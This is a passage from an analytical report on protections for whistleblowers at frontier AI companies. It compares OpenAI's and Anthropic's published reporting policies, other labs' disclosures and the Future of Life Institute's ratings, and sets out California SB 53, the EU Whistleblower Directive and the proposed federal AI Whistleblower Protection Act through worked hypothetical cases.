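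Rewards for AI whistleblowers would also have to be larger. The median employee of a listed US company earned about $50,600 in 2018, so an expected reward of $140,000 was nearly three years' pay. Kokotajlo thought he was giving up about $2 million. The employee in the earlier example needed more than $750,000, or more than $20 million if her report was unlikely to succeed. At the SEC's rates, the smaller reward would require a penalty of at least $2.5 million, and perhaps $7.5 million. The larger reward would exceed the cap that the Institute for Legal Reform proposes. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does unless the penalties are very large.

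Money may not make up for losing a career either. A third of the False Claims Act whistleblowers with online profiles changed industry, which an accountant can do without starting again. Someone who has spent ten years training large AI models has only a handful of comparable employers, and Beri and Baker point out that people in the industry tend to know each other. A source is also easier to identify at a company with a few thousand employees than at the organisations in their sample, which had a median of about 38,000 employees.

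Speed may be the biggest difference between these industries and frontier AI. Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing in 19 of their cases, and it had typically lasted about three years. Suits under the False Claims Act usually stay secret for about two years while the Justice Department investigates, and a court can dismiss the case if the whistleblower talks about it publicly in the meantime. That is tolerable when the aim is to recover stolen money, but an engineer who reports a faulty test two days before a launch needs someone to act within those two days. A reward that required her to keep quiet for two years could leave the public less informed than if she had gone to a reporter.

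## Company reporting policies as written

An engineer who finds a problem just before a launch depends mostly on her employer's own reporting channels, because the company could act on an internal report the same day. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier AI companies with public policies on how those channels work, and Anthropic had published only part of its rules.

### The two published policies

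OpenAI (2024) released a three-page reporting policy in October 2024. The company promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but said complaints about "business or policy decisions", including launches, would go to the teams responsible for the subject. A complaint that a launch was unsafe might therefore go to the people who had approved the launch.

OpenAI published the current version of its reporting policy in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as gaps in testing or breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing catastrophic risks. A compliance team now coordinates the reports.

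The revision dropped the 2024 policy's ban on staff trying to find out who had filed an anonymous report. The new policy instead assures staff that the company can't see metadata that would identify them. That helps against a technical search, but it doesn't stop anyone from guessing who filed a report when few people knew the facts.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own safety rules. Other misconduct falls under internal policies that the public can't read. Anthropic revised the whistleblowing policy in February 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that the new version had more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. Such inquiries could help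 the many AI staff who aren't sure whether what they have seen is serious.

| Question | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025, revised 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Officers, employees and extended workforce | Anyone working for OpenAI; in the EU, also former staff and others | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners |
| About what? | Misconduct and, separately, business decisions | Misconduct and, separately, AI safety concerns | Breaches of the RSP |
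| To whom? | Manager, HR, legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline | The same, plus compliance and security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with more channels since 2026 |
| How does anonymity work? | Through the hotline; staff may not try to identify the reporter | Through the hotline, which allows two-way messages | Through a platform run by NAVEX |
| What if executives are accused? | Some categories of report go to the board's audit committee | A check for conflicts of interest; the audit committee may be told | Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the president |
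| What deadlines apply? | None | For misconduct, two business days to acknowledge and 30 days for an update; for safety concerns, none | None that the Future of Life Institute credited |
| What feedback follows? | Case by case | For misconduct, the outcome as far as privacy allows; for safety concerns, notice that the review is over | No date promised |
| Is outside reporting protected? | Yes, to government agencies | Yes, to any authority and without telling OpenAI first; to the press only where EU law allows | Yes, to regulators; no protection for going to the press |

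OpenAI's policy is more limited for contractors than it appears in the table. In a footnote, OpenAI asks them to report first to the firm that employs them, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

### What the other companies disclose

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have internal policies but haven't published them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said this was because its policy "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since a policy written for employees can still be public, as OpenAI's is. A later review by the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had given no reasons.

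Most of what outsiders know about these three policies comes from the companies' own survey answers. Google DeepMind and xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's winter survey (2025), and Meta described its plans in the 2026 edition.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the public read? | Google's code of conduct | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | A statement that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |
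| What can staff report? | Breaches of law or safety rules, other safety concerns, pressure to cut corners, misleading claims | Under a protocol still being written, breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers | Breaches of law |
| Who receives reports? | Board, compliance, legal, HR, a dedicated officer, an outside party or an authority | Under the same protocol, a governance unit, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | A manager, legal, HR or an authority |
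| Can they be anonymous? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, under the protocol | Yes, but with no technical protection specified |
| What deadlines apply? | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update, 90 for an outcome | None given for the protocol | None |
| Is outside reporting protected? | Yes, broadly | Not described for the protocol | Only to a competent regulator |

On paper, Google DeepMind has the strictest timetable of any frontier AI company. Staff may go to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. But nobody outside the company can check these answers against the policy itself.

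Under Meta's planned protocol, all reports would end up with the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who wanted to accuse either of them would need another route. Meta's general whistleblower policy may provide one.

xAI's policy is the narrowest. An employee who discovered a dangerous flaw in a model might have nothing to report under it, because the flaw may break no law.

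The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft, but names it as one of several large firms that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. If those figures cover the whole company, they show little about how Microsoft treats reports from people who work on AI.

### One report, two procedures

Suppose a company promises in its published safety rules that staff will test each new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. On Tuesday an evaluator learns that the next model will launch on Thursday without the test, because the team ran out of time. She decides to report it.

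OpenAI's policy encourages employees to raise concerns first in ordinary discussions, such as a launch meeting. Employees who have tried that, or are afraid to, can write to the compliance team or report anonymously through the Integrity Line.

The compliance team then has to classify her report. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies count as misconduct, but "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is the first item on the list of safety concerns. The classification may therefore depend on whether somebody decided to skip the test or forgot it, and she probably doesn't know which.

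If the team treats the report as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, by Thursday. After checking for conflicts of interest, the company assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The evaluator should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

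If the team treats it as a safety concern, it asks experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can conclude that they did and take no further action, or refer the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team will tell her when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline. AIWI and the Future of Life Institute praise OpenAI's deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the misconduct procedure.

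Neither procedure delays the launch. Someone senior who reads the report in time could delay it, but the policy doesn't require anyone to. Under the 2024 policy she might have fared worse, because OpenAI could have treated her report as a complaint about a launch and sent it to the launch team.

At Anthropic, she could start by asking informally whether a missing test would breach the RSP. The answer may be unclear, because companies often word such promises loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept them. The rules also change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. If the company had made its promise elsewhere, such as in a system card, her report would probably fall under the general policy, which only insiders can read.

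If the missing test is a breach, she can report it anonymously through the NAVEX platform. Under the December 2025 policy, her report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. This could be quick, since the officer is presumably senior enough to demand the test. If she is complaining that the officer approved the launch, the report goes instead to Anthropic's president, a fellow executive who may also want the launch to go ahead.

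For an employee with two days left to act, Anthropic's route looks better as written because it is shorter. OpenAI's misconduct procedure is better if she wants to know a month later what happened, because it sets a date. California law entitles some people who report catastrophic risks to monthly updates, but OpenAI's policy doesn't mention these updates. Neither policy gives her a formal appeal if she disagrees with the result, though both leave her free to contact a regulator.

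### The ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them taken from international standards for whistleblowing systems. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI gets 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The institute gives a zero on any criterion for which it found no information, so a low score can mean that a company's policy is bad or that the company keeps it secret.

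The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although the policy offers it. Raising that score to ten would bring OpenAI's average to about 5.6, the same as Google's. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, and AIWI found no such procedure in the policy. Reducing that score to zero would cancel the gain.

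Google's score is also hard to interpret. It depends heavily on the company's survey answers, yet the institute gave Google zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, even though Google had said it does so. The institute may have wanted a document to confirm this.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is from executives, or whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, which may override a promise in a policy.

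### The campaign for publication

Since July 2025, AIWI had been pressing the companies to publish their reporting policies. More than 30 organisations and experts supported the campaign, including the Future of Life Institute, the other main critic of these policies. AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets, and that publishing it lets employees learn their rights and outsiders find gaps. It cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands in which Google's whistleblowing system ranked among the bottom three.

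The campaign may have had some effect. Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign began, and OpenAI revised its policy after AIWI sent it a detailed critique. But OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way.

Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender. The public has only AIWI's account. AIWI had approached the company's employees directly, and the company may have objected to that more than to publishing a policy. But threatening a group that supports whistleblowers is unlikely to convince staff that reporting is safe.

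### Why companies want to hear first

OpenAI says it asks staff to report internally because it wants to understand problems early and because evaluating a safety concern is a "high context endeavor" that outsiders would find difficult. In a statement accompanying the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said it still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, partly because its technology matters to US national security. Legally protected disclosures are exempt. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also cited trade secrets when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, although Anthropic later supported California's law.

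The first reason is the strongest because, in the invented case, only someone inside the company could run the missing test before Thursday. The argument about context is partly right, but the colleagues with the most context may have come to see the danger as normal, as the Challenger engineers did. Protecting trade secrets doesn't require staff to keep a concern from a regulator, and OpenAI's policy doesn't ask them to.

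Internal reporting may be better for the company than for the employee. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two groups aren't quite the same, but if they were, those who reported internally would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. Still, the figures support AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious.

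### What would show that a policy works

A written policy shows only what a company promised. Meta scores a respectable 4.7 for its policy, but it also obtained an arbitration order that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT, in January 2026, when the company's ban on retaliation was in force. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination, and readers can't tell from the policy whether that was the real reason.

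Outsiders would learn more from figures on how the policies are used. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they received and resolved, what they changed as a result, how many reports were anonymous, how many people complained of retaliation and how many reporters later left the company. The number of reports is ambiguous on its own, but combining a few of these figures would help. For example, if the total stayed steady while the anonymous share fell, staff would probably be growing less afraid.

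The Future of Life Institute would also like to see an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Unlike records of reports, a survey can include people who never reported anything.

Retaliation is harder to measure, because few companies will find themselves guilty of it. The share of people who leave after filing reports is a useful check, but it has to be compared with normal staff turnover. Suppose 15% of a company's staff leave in a typical year, and five of the 20 people who filed reports last year have since left. Even if people who file reports leave at the usual rate, five or more of the 20 would leave about 17% of the time. The company would have to publish several years of figures before anyone could draw a conclusion.

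None of the nine companies in the index publishes such figures, and all nine scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has come closest, promising in its policy to monitor compliance and hold internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, it had earlier shared some informal information about use of the channel in a review with METR. However, it hasn't committed to publishing results regularly.

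Many companies outside AI already publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which did so. This would be harder for a frontier AI company, because if it received only three safety reports in a year, describing the outcomes could reveal who had made them. It could combine several years of reports, or let an outside auditor read the files and publish only a conclusion.

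## Whistleblower laws for AI staff

An American company that has a reporting policy may still be able to dismiss staff at will. Whistleblower laws limit that freedom by forbidding employers to punish anyone for giving certain information to certain people, and they offer a remedy to anyone who is punished anyway.

Congress has usually written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy, covered since 1978, and airlines among the earlier examples. Congress hasn't yet passed one for AI, so AI staff depend on state laws and, in Europe, on a directive that has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

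### The parts of such a law

To be protected, a whistleblower has to be someone the law covers, reporting a kind of problem it covers to a recipient it recognizes. If she fails to meet any one of these conditions, she can lose all protection. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, treats each condition as a separate drafting decision.

The whistleblower also needs some basis for her belief. Most laws require the belief to be reasonable, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong, as long as a sensible person with the same information could have believed the same thing.

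If an employer punishes an employee who made a report, the usual American rules require her to show in court that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing without the report.

The last two parts are the remedies and the effect on contracts. The effect on contracts matters because a right to report gives an employee little protection if she can sign it away on her first day.

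The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill.

| | SB 53 (in force) | EU directive, for the AI Act (in force) | S.1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
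| About what? | Serious danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of SB 53's rules for developers | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a serious danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom? | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Internal channels, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public under conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues |
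| With what belief? | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Who proves what? | Employee: contributing factor. Employer: clear and convincing evidence of another reason | Employee: a report and a harm. Employer: a justified reason | As in California |
| What remedies? | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
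| Can contracts remove the right? | Developers may not make contracts that prevent protected reports | No, including through arbitration agreements | No, including through arbitration agreements |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

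The law protects warnings about danger even if nobody has broken a rule, but it defines the danger narrowly. The warning must concern a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

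The definition of a covered employee is also narrow. An engineer who tests models for hacking ability probably qualifies, but a product engineer who overhears the result probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

That general right covers more than it did before SB 53, because the law made several kinds of bad safety practice illegal. A large developer must now comply with its own published safety framework, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company skips a test that it promised in its framework, any employee who reports this is reporting a breach of law. The engineer with the faulty hacking test may also have a violation to report if the company publishes the low score. SB 53 excuses statements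 made reasonably and in good faith, but the company would find it harder to use that excuse once she has told her manager that the test was faulty.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made a report. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone it accuses. This addresses the problem of warnings that never reach the board, though quarterly sharing may be too slow when a launch is imminent.

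California's law requires all frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or a yearly letter that staff acknowledge. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), though generally critical, counts this among the law's strengths. This requirement could help the many staff who, AIWI found, don't know about their company's reporting system.

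Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. This may be the law's most useful remedy for someone facing years of litigation. But SB 53 doesn't prohibit compulsory arbitration, so a company with terms like OpenAI's could still try to move the main dispute into a private hearing.

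From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The report will leave out warnings that staff gave only to their employer or to a federal agency. Because the law covers so few companies, the attorney general may also have to withhold details to avoid identifying anyone.

### New York and Illinois

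The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety, appears to contain no employee protections. Staff there may need them less, because Section 740 of the state's labor law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that most other states protect only reports of legal violations.

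Illinois is another exception. Since 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports to public bodies about similar dangers, regardless of what its frontier safety law adds.

An engineer in New York is protected when warning the authorities about a model that might kill ten people, but a colleague in San Francisco who gives the same warning may have no protection. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco.

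### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of listed EU laws. The list has included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including job applicants and the staff of a company's suppliers. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer has to justify its actions.

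A whistleblower in the EU can report to her employer, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. But for its first eight months, people who used the tool had no protection under the AI Act if their employer found out.

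The directive protects reports of breaches, but not of dangers as such. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so an engineer who thinks her company has left such a risk unaddressed can argue that this is a breach. She can also report a likely breach before it happens, for example when a launch is approaching. It is less clear what she could report about a model the company uses only internally, because the Act mainly regulates models on the European market.

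Geography also limits the directive. Someone in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but a European employment law will probably not help her if her employer dismisses her there. SB 53 won't necessarily help her either, because it doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient of reports.

### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S.1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and would set no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover contractors and former staff nationwide.

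Under the bill, an employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill allows up to six years to sue, and sometimes up to ten, but the complaint must still come first. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to file a complaint.

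The bill offers no rewards, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out. It can therefore make reporting less risky, but it gives little incentive to someone who thinks a report is pointless.

The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the quoted words, which they say are unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

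They may overstate the burden, because the bill also protects an employee who reasonably believes, but can't prove, that the company failed to respond. But her belief would have to be reasonable on both points, and no court has yet decided what an appropriate response to a dangerous AI model is. A lawyer could therefore give her only cautious advice, which might keep her quiet.

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to make three further changes: banning contracts that discourage reporting, protecting unpaid outside testers, and stating that taking back equity is retaliation.

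The bill would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office report that found sweeping agreements deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. They recommend copying the SEC's rule 21F-17, which makes merely imposing such an agreement an offence and was the basis of the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. SB 53 already has a similar ban for the employees it covers. A ban needs an agency willing to enforce it, though. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal year 2024, but Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, reports that the agency has since made such cases a lower priority.

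The proposal on outside testers would help people like Nathan Labenz, who lost his access to GPT-4 after talking to a board member. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower, so it leaves out volunteers and academics. Gitau and colleagues explain that it also leaves out most staff of evaluation organisations, because they are employed by those organisations and often test models under unpaid partnerships. They suggest protecting anyone a developer has given access under a written agreement. That would cover METR's researchers, but not an academic who studies the public product without the company's permission.

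The size of the remedy depends most on whether back pay includes equity, and courts have disagreed about whether it does. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. Double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity and $480,000 to $620,000 without it. The frightened employee in the earlier model stood to lose $2 million. Even if she were sure of winning $620,000, she would risk losing $1.38 million. At a 10% chance of retaliation, that is an expected loss of $138,000, and she would speak only if the expected loss were below $50,000. She would also need compensation for most of her lost shares, which the bill's general clause on damages might or might not provide.

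Gitau and colleagues also want to protect staff on work visas, who can lose their right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. Under their proposal, a person who credibly showed that retaliation had put her visa at risk could keep working for up to two years, and longer while her complaint was pending. They propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

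### One warning, three listeners

Suppose an engineer tests models for a large developer in San Francisco. She finds that an unreleased model can help criminals break into hospital networks, and estimates that one attack could do $300 million of damage. The company plans to release the model with filters that she thinks people will easily get around. It has run every test it promised and described the results accurately, and as far as she knows, it has broken no rules.

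Bullock and Arnold (2025) use a similar example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* to argue for the federal bill, but the company in their example also misrepresents its test results in public. Such misrepresentation could now violate SB 53, so a company that tells the truth is the harder case.

**She tells a regulator.** In California, her job qualifies for protection under SB 53, but the risk she is reporting doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic for two reasons. She expects less than $1 billion of damage and no mass casualties, and humans would be directing the attacks. If she had good reason to think the model could carry out a $2 billion attack by itself, SB 53 would protect her if she reported it to the attorney general or a federal authority. She would still have to choose the right office, because California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of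 safety incidents but isn't on SB 53's list of recipients for employees' reports.

If she worked in Paris, she could go to the AI Office, provided she had reasonable grounds to think that launching with weak filters would breach the AI Act. The proposed federal act would probably protect her, since $300 million of damage to hospitals is a substantial danger and she can describe it specifically. The company would answer that its filters were an appropriate response to that danger.

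**She tells an outside evaluator.** Suppose the regulator doesn't reply and she describes the problem to a researcher at METR. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators as recipients. Under the federal bill, she could argue that an evaluator working for the company has authority to investigate, but that would be hard to show if the company neither pays the evaluator nor gives it any power over the launch. In Europe, a company can appoint an outside organisation to run its reporting channel, and a report to that organisation would count as internal. Otherwise, the directive doesn't clearly cover a private conversation with an evaluator. If the company has authorised her to talk to METR, she can rely on that permission, though it is easier to withdraw than a legal right.

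**She tells a journalist.** She would have no protection under SB 53 or the federal bill. The EU directive would protect her if she had already reported the suspected breach to the authorities and they hadn't acted in time, usually three months. She could go public sooner if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent or the authorities were unlikely to deal with it.

| She tells | California | EU, if she works there | S.1792, if passed |
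|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Only about a catastrophic risk or a breach | If she reasonably suspects a breach | Probably protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Only if the evaluator runs the company's channel | Probably not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | For a suspected breach, under conditions | Not protected |

The order of these conversations matters too. If the company dismisses her after the article appears, it can say it did so because she leaked confidential information, which may well be true. Her earlier report to the regulator was lawful, but she would now have trouble showing that it contributed to her dismissal, so she could lose protection for the report as well.

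Gitau and colleagues would bring the federal bill closer to the European rule by protecting public disclosure if official channels had failed, the danger was imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. One objection to the "Right to Warn" letter was that employees would judge for themselves whether a process had failed. The proposal partly answers this, because a court could later decide whether their judgment was reasonable. But many AI staff already expect official reports to be futile, and if courts accepted that expectation as reasonable, the exception could cover a large share of cases. The proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets.

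### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer who wants to punish a whistleblower will give a false reason for doing so, which lawyers call a pretext. Sayidali and colleagues use the case of Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed after she objected to a product launch, and argue that the near-impossibility of proving retaliation is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

The reason a company gives for dismissing a whistleblower is often partly true. The question is then whether it would have dismissed her for that reason alone. The best evidence is how the company treated other employees who did the same thing, and the company holds those records, as OpenAI does for the October dismissals. She may have copied some of the records before leaving, but that could itself be a reason to dismiss her.

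Anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove, because the whistleblower has to show that her manager knew or suspected it was her. Debevoise advises companies that learn a whistleblower's identity to share it with as few people as possible. This protects her, because a manager who doesn't know about the report can't punish her for it, but it also gives the company a good defence if the manager guessed.

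Timing is often the only evidence an employee has that she was punished for reporting. Under its general whistleblower statute, California presumes that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. SB 53's own rules contain no such presumption, and Gitau and colleagues want to add one to the federal bill.

Whether the presumption is usually right depends on how much more often companies dismiss people who report than other staff. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff in any 90 days, but 6% of those who have just made a report. Then two-thirds of the dismissals that follow a report are retaliation, since 2% would have been dismissed anyway. If the company dismisses 3% of those who report, only a third are retaliation, and the presumption is wrong more often than right. Frontier AI companies could show which case is closer to the truth, but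 they don't publish the figures, which is a good reason to make them carry the burden of proof.

Those dismissals also show how the law's limits on recipients and subject matter interact. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Proving that this was the whole reason for his dismissal wouldn't be enough under SB 53, because METR isn't one of the recipients the law lists. He might have a stronger claim if he could show that OpenAI punished him for concerns he had raised with his managers, but the law protects those concerns only if they were about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

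### Objections to the laws

The most common worry is that a disgruntled employee will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold reply that the federal bill protects only reports to officials or within the company, so an employee who took secrets to a competitor or the press would have no defence. California goes further by exempting employees' reports from its public records law and requiring the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The federal bill has no such rule, although reports can go to any member of Congress, and some members speak to reporters daily. Adding California's rule to the federal bill would answer most of the objection.

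Companies might also object that nobody knows what "substantial and specific danger" means. Gitau and colleagues point out that the phrase comes from the law protecting federal employees and that courts have interpreted it for three decades. Those rulings answer the objection well for known hazards, but less well for predictions about a new kind of model. Bullock and Arnold concede that the bill will probably not protect people who report highly speculative fears.

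California's numbers don't make the engineer's decision much easier, even though they look more precise, because she would have to judge whether an attack that has never happened would cost more or less than $1 billion. A vague standard may serve her better, because a court would ask whether her concern was reasonable, not whether her estimate reached a threshold.

Managers may fear that they will be unable to dismiss anyone who has filed a report. All three laws let an employer act for reasons unrelated to the report, and SB 53 repeats this in its rules on temporary orders. Bullock and Arnold add that a company can comply just by not retaliating, which is little burden. This is slightly too optimistic, because Debevoise recommends that companies consider consulting lawyers before even cutting off a whistleblower's computer access, and that they document their investigations. Team leaders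 with a difficult employee will notice these extra steps.

The 90-day presumption would strengthen the managers' objection, because an employee who expected to lose her job could file a report first. Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment suggests that this risk is greatest when a claimed belief is enough to gain protection, but these laws also require the belief to be reasonable. For a frontier AI company, a few opportunistic reports a year seem tolerable if the regulator can recognise them quickly.

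### What Congress may do

S.1792 has made little progress. In 2025, 22 organisations wrote in support of it to the chairman of the committee that holds it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported that it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

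Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the passage of this year's bill was in doubt in mid-November because of disputes over military spending and Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The election needn't hurt the proposal's chances in the long run. Democrats will hold the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and half of the Senate bill's original sponsors are Democrats.

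S.1792 has no clause overriding state law, but other federal proposals do. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, would override some state AI laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it isn't yet clear whether the bill would remove state protections for employees.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). This raises the same question of whether federal law would replace only the duties on developers or the employee protections too.

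California's whistleblower protections could shrink even if Congress didn't change them. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic dangers and reports that a developer has broken the law's own rules. If a federal law replaced those rules, the second protection would have nothing to cover. An engineer could still warn about a model that might kill more than 50 people, but she would need a federal law to protect her if she reported a skipped test or a false safety statement. S.1792 would cover reports of breaches of federal law, but it might not have passed by then.

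## Outside evaluators, compulsory disclosure and inspection for fear

Whistleblower laws help only once an employee has decided to speak, but other remedies don't depend on that decision. Outside evaluators can read a company's records, legislators can require the company itself to report, and inspectors can ask staff whether they are afraid. Frontier AI companies have begun to let evaluators in, and the law already requires some reporting. No official seems to check these companies for such fear, but the US nuclear regulator has done so at power plants since the 1990s.

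### The terms of METR's work at OpenAI

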